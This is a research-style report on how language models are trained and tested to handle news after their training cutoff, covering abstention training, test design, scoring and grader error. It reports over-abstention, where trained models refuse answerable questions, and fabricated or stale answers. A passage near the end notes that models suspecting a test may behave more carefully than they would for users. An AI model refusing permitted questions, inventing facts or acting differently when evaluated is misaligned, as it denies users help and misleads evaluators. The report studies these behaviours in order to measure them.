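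GPT-5.4 revealed the outcome in 22% of its answers, so the small model was far better at this task than its teacher. Critique training worked less well on longer, encyclopedia-style texts, where the share of claims from after the cutoff fell only from 22% to 14%. When the researchers replaced the critiques about dates with general fact-checking, the share stayed at 22%. Fact-checking alone doesn't catch claims from after the cutoff because they can be true.

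The task is almost the reverse of answering questions about today's news, since the later facts were in these models' training data and the models had to withhold them. The measure for single questions counts an answer as a failure only if it matches the real outcome. A model that invented a different winner for an election would score as well as one that abstained, so the 0.75% doesn't show how often the model made things up.

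Training a model to criticise its drafts could still be useful. From the two dates alone, the model could notice that "Parliament passed the housing bill last night" describes December 2026 while its information ends in April. The critiques would need a second rule for stale answers such as "The prime minister is Anna Berg", which uses only information from before the cutoff but wrongly presents it as current.

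### Labels that expire

To use any of these methods, a developer needs to find out which questions the model can't answer, and these differ from model to model. Suppose a developer collects "I don't know" examples for a model whose training text ends in April 2026, then reuses them for a successor whose text ends in October. The successor would learn to decline questions about that summer that it could answer. A smaller model with the same cutoff may retain less, so training it on the larger model's confident answers would teach it to guess. Training a model on replies from another company's model would teach it to imitate that model's limits, and perhaps to state the wrong cutoff.

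The boundary between what a model knows and doesn't know can also move during training. Wei and colleagues tried adding fixed labels for unknown questions to their three-way reward. In tests with retrieval, the average score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, fell slightly from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers attribute the drop to the labels, which came from the original model and were not updated as the model learned. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it scores the current model's own attempts.

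A reward with three outcomes works less well for facts that change, however. Suppose a grader marks answers against a list of office-holders from December 2026, which names Jonas Lind as prime minister. If the grader checks only for his name, it will mark "Anna Berg was prime minister in April 2026" wrong, even though the statement is true. If another country's leader hasn't changed, an answer earns the same mark with or without a date, so training doesn't encourage the model to include one. Because the three outcomes don't include hedged answers, a developer would have to add separate scores for dated answers, much as OpenAI ranks confident and hedged replies.

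### Learning the phrase without the knowledge behind it

A model can learn to say "I don't know" more often without learning when to say it. In one experiment, Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the answers in a set of medical questions with "I don't know", fine-tuned Granite on the set, and then applied their three-way reward. The model declined 21% of the test questions, up from 7%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 48% to 49%, so it had hardly learned to pick out the ones it would get wrong.

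The reason for trying random labels was that Granite almost never answered "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems before training, and reinforcement learning can't reward a reply the model never produces. Trained with the reward alone, Granite got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and declined none. Trained on the randomly labelled examples first, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. The extra step reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points but right answers by 31.

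Abstention can also spread to subjects that were not in the training data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model with "I don't know" examples on factual questions, then gave it school mathematics problems. It declined 91% and solved 2%, whereas the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined only 3% and solved 85%. Similarly, a model trained to decline questions about news from October 2026 might also refuse to explain how elections work.

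Training can also make a model decline too rarely. Zhou and colleagues tested their small model on 1,531 unanswerable questions about supplied passages, a type it had not trained on. Before training, it correctly declined 1,266 of them, but it also declined 1,047 questions that had an answer. After reinforcement learning on the easier questions about time, it correctly declined only 11, apparently because it had learned to almost never decline. Fine-tuning a larger model without reinforcement learning raised the number it correctly declined from 193 to 1,062.

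### Other languages, and no search tool

The earlier tests across languages suggest that a model trained in English to say when it doesn't know may not do so as reliably in Hindi. Translating the training examples would help with the phrasing but could make some labels wrong. A model may recall a fact when asked in English but not in Amharic, so training it on a translated "I am sure" would teach it to guess in Amharic. The developer would have to retest what the model knows in each language.

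Similarly, a model trained only on questions that search could answer may keep answering when it has no search tool. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training a model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer even with the retrieved text. Under that rule, the model should answer a question about last week's election if its search found the answer, but abstain if it has no search tool.

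In Wei and colleagues' tests, Llama trained with the three-way reward declined to answer 24% of questions when it had retrieved text and 45% of the same questions when it did not. The difference would be much larger for same-day news. A developer could include each question in the training data twice, once with search results and once with no search tool listed, and prefer a different reply each time. OpenAI's training with broken tools is similar, but a model also needs examples in which it never had the tool.

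### Training compared with a system prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put the current date, the training cutoff and a rule for answering questions about recent news in the system prompt. This takes a few dozen words and works immediately. The system prompt has to supply the date in any case, and the developer can correct a wrong cutoff there without retraining the model.

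In Ding and colleagues' tests, the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Both worked better before the question than after it. A system prompt that gives only today's date may therefore be less effective than one that also includes the model's cutoff date and instructions for handling later events. But instructions were much less effective than training in that study, and the large commercial models still broke the date limit in 21% to 42% of their answers.

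A prompt can also supply missing events, but models don't always infer their consequences. When Zheng and colleagues put their invented facts in the prompt, models answered 91% of the questions about a single fact correctly, but only 33% of those about an event's consequences. If a prompt says that Jonas Lind is now prime minister, the model should get the name right, but it may still describe Berg's tax plan as current policy.

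Training is more useful than prompting when nobody writes a suitable prompt, as in a tutoring app built on an API or a model running on somebody's laptop. It can teach the model a cautious default, such as saying what date its information is from when it names an office-holder and the conversation gives no date. Training can also make prompts work better, as it did when van Adrichem and colleagues trained a model with system prompts that included a date.

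The most useful training examples would probably combine the two by repeating a question under different prompts. For example, a model whose information ends in April 2026 might be asked "Who is prime minister?" If the prompt gives the date as 2 May 2026, a plain "Anna Berg" is a reasonable reply. If it gives the date as 5 December 2026, or gives no date, the preferred reply adds "as of April 2026". Ding and colleagues built their data in a similar way, with twelve versions of each question that varied the cutoff, the wording and the position of the instruction. When they trained a model on only one type of instruction and tested it on another, it revealed the later outcome in at most 4.5% of its answers, so it had learned more than a fixed wording.

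## How can the behaviour be tested?

Developers vary their training examples so that a model learns a habit and not just a phrase. Testing whether it has learned the habit requires questions about events before and after the model's effective cutoff. A model that declines every question would get a perfect score on a test limited to this morning's headlines, and a model that answers every question would do well on a test limited to older events such as the 2023 election. Each published test covers part of the problem, and a tester with a news archive can combine them.

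### Choosing the events

Suppose a tester examines the model whose training text ends in April 2026, and it is now December. The tester would first measure the effective cutoff with dated questions, as Pęzik and colleagues did, because the stated cutoff may be months too late. If the effective cutoff is January, the tester could collect 100 old events from before mid-2025 and 100 new ones from after April 2026. Events from the months in between would go in a separate group because it is unclear whether the model should know them.

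A test that compares questions about old and new events should use events that differ only in date. If the old events are general elections and the new ones are village council votes, the model may decline to answer questions about the new ones only because they are obscure. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows why an abstention rate needs a matched comparison. Eight models received multiple-choice science questions in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Whether or not the models could search, most of their abstentions had little to do with whether the right answer was among the options.

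*DeclineCraft* closely matched its answerable and unanswerable questions by producing both in the same way. It took 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft from wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and 300 unanswerable ones from pages created later. One model wrote all of them, following the same five steps. The paper then excluded questions containing "new", "recently", a month or a year, because such words would have revealed which subjects were recent.

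The tester also has to check that the new events are new to the model. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* asked GPT-4o-mini about 20 events it was not supposed to know, and excluded the 12 that the model reported knowing reliably. But models are poor judges of what they know. *DeclineCraft* used a stronger check, putting the unanswerable questions to each model without retrieval and marking the answers against the later pages. If a model can name Jonas Lind as prime minister, his appointment is not new to that model.

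Invented events are hard to make because they can turn out to be real. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into 62,411 terms and names, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Such a collection can't rule out an event from last month, so a tester who invents recent events has to search current news. Each invented event should also have a past date, as in "the arrest of Jonas Lind on 14 November 2026", because an undated arrest could still happen later.

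### Varying the question

Each event then appears in two wordings:

| Event | Neutral wording | Assuming wording | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, real | Did Clara Holm resign as finance minister in 2024? | Why did Clara Holm resign in 2024? | Confirms it and gives the reason |
| Old, invented | Did police arrest Clara Holm in 2024? | Why did police arrest Clara Holm in 2024? | Has no record of it, and would expect to have one |
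| New, real | Did Anna Berg resign in October 2026? | Why did Anna Berg resign in October 2026? | Doesn't know, because its information ends in April |
| New, invented | Did police arrest Jonas Lind in November 2026? | Why did police arrest Jonas Lind in November 2026? | Doesn't know, because its information ends in April |

*Illustrative questions.*

The last two rows have the same good reply because the model cannot tell them apart. If its replies differ, either its training data included some of the new events after all, or its replies depend on how likely each event sounds.

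Testers can measure how far a model goes along with a question by asking whether an invented thing exists, asking what it means, and comparing the answers. When Jung and Gonen tested six open models working from memory, the models supplied invented information 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Across all the questions, rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, so the choice of model mattered even more than the wording.

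Testers can ask a model the same questions with and without today's date in the system prompt to find out whether it gives stale answers because it doesn't know the date or because it doesn't use it. If the model adds a caveat such as "as of April 2026" only when the prompt includes the date, the problem is that it doesn't know the date otherwise. If it never adds one, it isn't using the date it was given. When the prompt omits the date, the questions must omit it too, since a phrase like "in October 2026" shows that October has arrived.

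Asking the same question under two dates also helps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) applies this method to models that check whether a cited document is still in force. In a pilot, one open model objected to almost every old document whatever the date. It would have seemed excellent at catching outdated documents if the researchers had not also asked about dates when those documents were still valid. Likewise, a model that gives the same warning about Anna Berg on 2 May and 5 December is hedging out of habit.

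Testers can leave search out of the model's list of tools to see whether it recognises that it cannot search. They can also include a search tool that returns an error to see whether the model reports the failure. A model that does well in one condition may do poorly in the other, as OpenAI's tests with a broken browser and a missing image showed.

Testers can isolate the effect of language by translating the same questions. If they instead write questions about local events for each language, the results will also depend on the country. Native speakers should check the translations, because a model may fail a badly translated question that it would answer correctly in a good translation.

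The full test has up to 9,600 questions, with 100 events in each row of the table, two wordings, two date conditions, two search conditions and three languages. The tester should also record whether the model reasons at length before replying. In *DeclineCraft*, turning on this reasoning without retrieval significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average, and most of the lost abstentions became denials. In one case with retrieved pages, Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor, a recent addition to Minecraft, was "not a recognized item in the game".

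A stale fact can also enter a reply when the question isn't about that fact. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked models to suggest leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge for their cities. Anne Hidalgo had left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026, so a reply recommending her was out of date. When asked directly, models with search and high reasoning effort nearly always found out that somebody had died. Accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points when they were asked only for recommendations.

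For testing a model without search, the method used to select the questions is more useful than these scores. It kept a question only if the model, with search off, named the outdated person in every one of several replies. The share of draft questions that pass this filter would be a strict measure of how often outdated facts appear in a model's advice.

### Measuring the errors

The tester should collect free-text replies, because offering answer options inflated accuracy in the audit of news chatbots. The tester should also label each reply for several things.

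*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why one label per reply is not enough. It recorded abstaining and attempting an answer separately. When the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 was altered to make it abstain more, it abstained in 88% of replies, but in 60% it also attempted an answer. When the question is about news, a reply that does both may be a sensible hedge, such as "Anna Berg, as of April 2026", or a fabrication with a disclaimer, such as "I can't look up today's news, but Parliament passed the housing bill last night".

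| Measure | Replies that count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | Present invented events, details, quotations or searches as real | All replies, reported separately for old, new and invented events |
| False denial rate | Say that the event did not happen | Replies about new, real events |
| Stale answer rate | Give the old fact as current | Replies about facts that changed after the cutoff |
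| Over-abstention rate | Decline to answer | Questions the model gets right when it has to answer |

Denials of invented new events should be counted separately. They happen to be true, but the model had no basis for them and would probably deny real events in the same way. Counting denials as abstentions changed *DeclineCraft*'s finding about reasoning.

To measure over-abstention, the tester has to ask the declined questions again and request a best guess, without the answer options that FinDendro offered.

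For calibration, the tester asks how likely each answer is to be true today and calculates the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *q*ᵢ is the stated confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the outcome, 1 or 0. A score of zero is perfect, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. A better score can come from better-calibrated confidence or from more knowledge, so the tester should check separately whether about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

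Rare errors need large samples. If a model invents nothing in 100 replies, its true fabrication rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Two models, several rankings

Suppose two models answer 100 old and 100 new questions. Model A declines all 200. Model B gets 90 of the old ones right and declines the other 10. Of the new ones, it declines 80 and invents answers to 20. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error costs *c*, then

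score of A = 0

score of B = 90 − 20*c*

The ranking reverses at *c* = 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5. B scores 30 for the pub quiz (*c* = 3), so it is the better choice. It scores −90 for the school textbook (*c* = 9), so a model that gives no answers is better.

Other common measures disagree about the same 200 replies:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 0% | 45% |
| New questions declined (recall) | 100% | 80% |
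| Share of abstentions that were on new questions (precision) | 50% | 89% |
| Fabrication rate, new questions | 0% | 20% |
| Errors among all replies that were not right | 0% | 18% |

*Calculated from the example.*

A developer can make either model look better by reporting only one of these rows. The fairest summary would give the rates and the value of *c* at which the ranking changes, and leave the choice of *c* to whoever will use the model.

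### What existing tests cover

*AbstentionBench* comes closest to testing stale knowledge without search. It has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. For part of its stale category, the researchers compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a question set with regularly updated answers. If an answer had changed between versions, the model was expected to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, abstained on 95% of stale questions, and the researchers consider this category saturated.

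That result may make the model look better than it is. In a smaller selection with 100 questions per dataset, the same model abstained on only 74% of stale questions. At least one question is about the "current" score of the "most recent" season of a television series, and this wording is a clue that the answer may have changed. The automatic grader's input also includes whether the model was supposed to abstain, which could influence the grade. The grader counts an answer given as of a certain date as an abstention, which suits questions about office-holders, but it can't distinguish a useful hedge from a bare refusal. All the questions are in English.

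Other tests penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and scores abstentions as zero, which amounts to *c* = 1. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, states that the questions require no tools or supplied text. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and 79% right answers. About 12% of its answers must therefore be wrong, and roughly 9% partial or declined. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer somewhat more than half the time.

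Artificial Analysis calls this last figure, shown in the final row of the table above, the hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest, at 4%. The Decoder reported 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change alone is very unlikely to explain such a large drop. The hallucination rate is probably a better guide than the net score to whether a model without search will admit that it doesn't know today's news. It is still an indirect guide, because the test covers subjects such as law, health and software, not recent events.

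OpenAI's Model Spec Evals test general behaviour. According to Guo and Wolfe, the set has 596 prompts for 225 rules in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply with a median grade of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

These scores provide very little information about news. With fewer than three prompts per rule on average, the result for any rule on outdated information would depend on a handful of replies. A prompt can also include the output of tools, so the overall score mixes replies with and without outside text. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or real use.

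The charity Full Fact tests timeliness directly in its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, which also scores chatbots' replies for factuality, transparency, consistency and civic responsibility. Timeliness includes whether a model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. For the benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff marked by hand the replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and asylum support.

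Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Leading chatbots can search, so some of the stale answers may come from old web pages rather than training data. The daily repetition is worth copying for models without search, because if a model gives a stale answer one day in seven, a single-day test has only a one in seven chance of catching it.

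In August, Full Fact (2026) published an analysis of chatbots' replies about fake images and false claims. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles on the subject. A tester could use the same before-and-after design to check that search is off. A model that answers only from its weights can't use an article published yesterday, so if its answers improve after publication, somebody has probably changed the prompt or the model has found a source.

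### Why the questions expire

The correct answers to a test can change when a developer retrains a model, because the new training data may cover events that were previously too recent. If the next version's training text runs to the end of November 2026, "I don't know" will no longer be the right reply about Anna Berg's resignation, and a tester who kept the old labels would penalise the model for knowing the answer. Published questions can also end up in training data. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private for comparison, and in October 2026 the average score of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between public and private questions. That is reassuring for this test, but it is weak evidence about questions that have been public for longer.

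Researchers have tried several ways to keep test questions current. Phukan and colleagues describe two early ones. RealTimeQA released a new set of questions every week, based on news quizzes, while FreshQA, from 2023, kept the same questions and had people check the answers every week. Both take steady human work. *BlindToChange* automatically collects deaths and departures from office from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and *DeclineCraft* can be rebuilt from newer wiki pages. Automatic collection favours events that are well recorded in databases, so a tester would still have to add local news by hand.

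The answers to old questions change too. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular question sets for facts that can change. Between 24% and 64% of the answers to questions about such facts were out of date by July 2025. One set from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" was marked wrong. On another set, GPT-4o-mini's answers were up to date but marked wrong for 24% of the questions about changeable facts. These figures are approximate because the paper's method of finding current answers was about 90% accurate.

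Every entry in the answer key needs a date. "Why did Anna Berg resign?" had a false premise in September 2026, but she had resigned by late October. If the tester collects replies in September and grades them in December, "She has not resigned" will look like a false denial, although it was true when the model wrote it.

### When the grader is out of date

Reading 9,600 replies is tedious, so testers usually have a second language model, which has its own training cutoff, grade them. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced answers in several answer keys with other names and gave graders replies that matched either the original key or the altered one. They instructed the graders to follow the key they received.

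| Grader, FreshQA questions | Original key | Random replacement | Original key | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 100% | 99.7% |

*Share of correct verdicts, from Lee and colleagues. Each replacement has its own set of questions.*

Graders often rejected a reply that matched the altered key because it contradicted what they had learned in training. Better instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. A grader that learned Anna Berg's name in training could likewise reject a correct reply naming Jonas Lind. News should be closer to the plausible replacements than to the random ones, since a new prime minister is normally a politician. GPT-5 handled the plausible replacements almost perfectly. A very surprising event might be more like a random replacement.

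Newer models may not be more reliable graders. *Task Matters* (2025) found that, of the models it tested, GPT-5.2's performance dropped most when the text it was given contradicted its memory, and suggested that stronger models could be more biased as graders. Lee and colleagues measured grading more directly but didn't test GPT-5.2, so a tester has to check each grader separately.

Giving the grader a list of recent changes can make it miss errors if the list is incomplete. Shah and colleagues had four models check answers that cited replaced technical standards, with both the old and new documents available. For 24 of these answers, the models were also given a record that wrongly listed the old document as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the documents alone but only 1 when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to 9. Warning the models that the record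 might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the three stronger models, but also led to some false alarms. Similarly, a list of office-holders that omits a resignation could lead a grader to pass an outdated answer.

Even a fairly accurate grader can swamp a rare error. The *AbstentionBench* grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Suppose a grader is wrong 12% of the time in both directions, and a model really invents news in 2% of its replies:

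measured rate = 0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.12 ≈ 14%

Because the measured rate is seven times the true one, the tester should read every reply that the grader marks as a fabrication or false denial, plus a random sample of the rest. The tester can also check the grader as OpenAI did for its Model Spec Evals. Staff wrote sample replies, had people label them, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts. For news, the samples should include true replies about surprising events from after the grader's cutoff.

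Grading errors do more damage if a developer also uses the grader for training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe a grader that rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with it refused 98% of new questions of that kind. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it got 94% right, so it hadn't lost the answers. Neither its overall accuracy nor its abstention rate showed the damage. A tester should therefore break down the results by type of question, because a model can have a good average and still refuse every question about, say, former prime ministers.

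### Dates that the tester does not control

A model may receive the date even when the tester leaves it out of the prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying one and got the right answer. Adding a system prompt didn't remove the hidden date. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum post from February 2026, a developer describes telling four models to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models did so, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, and its response said that date came from a message with higher priority than the developer's.

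Each of these models answered only once, and providers may have changed their prompts since. A tester can easily check whether a model already has the date by asking it what day it is before running the half of the test without a date. If it gives the right day, that half isn't measuring how the model answers without a date. Running an open model on the tester's own computer avoids the problem, since the tester can see all the text the model receives.

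Testers fix the date in the prompt so that they can repeat the test months later, but a date that conflicts with other clues may also make a model suspect that the situation is artificial. Gemini 3 Pro treated even the true date as fiction. A model that believes it is in a test may hedge more carefully than it would for a user. The safest approach is to run the test on the date that the prompt gives, with questions phrased as people type them. The final reply may not show the model's suspicion, so where its reasoning is visible, the tester can also compare replies whose reasoning mentions a test with those whose reasoning doesn't.

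### Watching real use

A built test shows how a model behaves on each kind of question, but not how often people ask each kind. The comparison of models A and B assumed equal numbers of old and new questions. If a share *n* of real questions concerns new events, B's average score per question is

(1 − *n*) × 0.9 − *n* × 0.2 × *c*

and the ranking flips at *c* = 4.5 × (1 − *n*) ÷ *n*. In a tutoring app where 10% of the questions are about new events, B is better unless an error does more than 40 times as much harm as a right answer does good. In an app where 90% are, A is better as soon as *c* exceeds 0.5. A developer needs real conversations to find out which case applies.

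Real conversations contain questions that no tester would have thought of, like those about Venezuela on the morning of 3 January. A developer could save a sample of replies about recent events, with users' consent and without their names, and grade them a few weeks later when the facts are clearer. The record should include the date, the system prompt, the list of tools and whether a search ran, because otherwise nobody can tell a failed search from a model that never had the tool. Replaying the same conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does before some releases, would show whether an update has made false denials more common.

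Users' complaints are a weaker signal, because people seldom notice that an answer is out of date. Monitoring also misses models that people run on their own machines, since no developer sees the replies. For those models, a public test with regularly updated questions may be the only evidence available.
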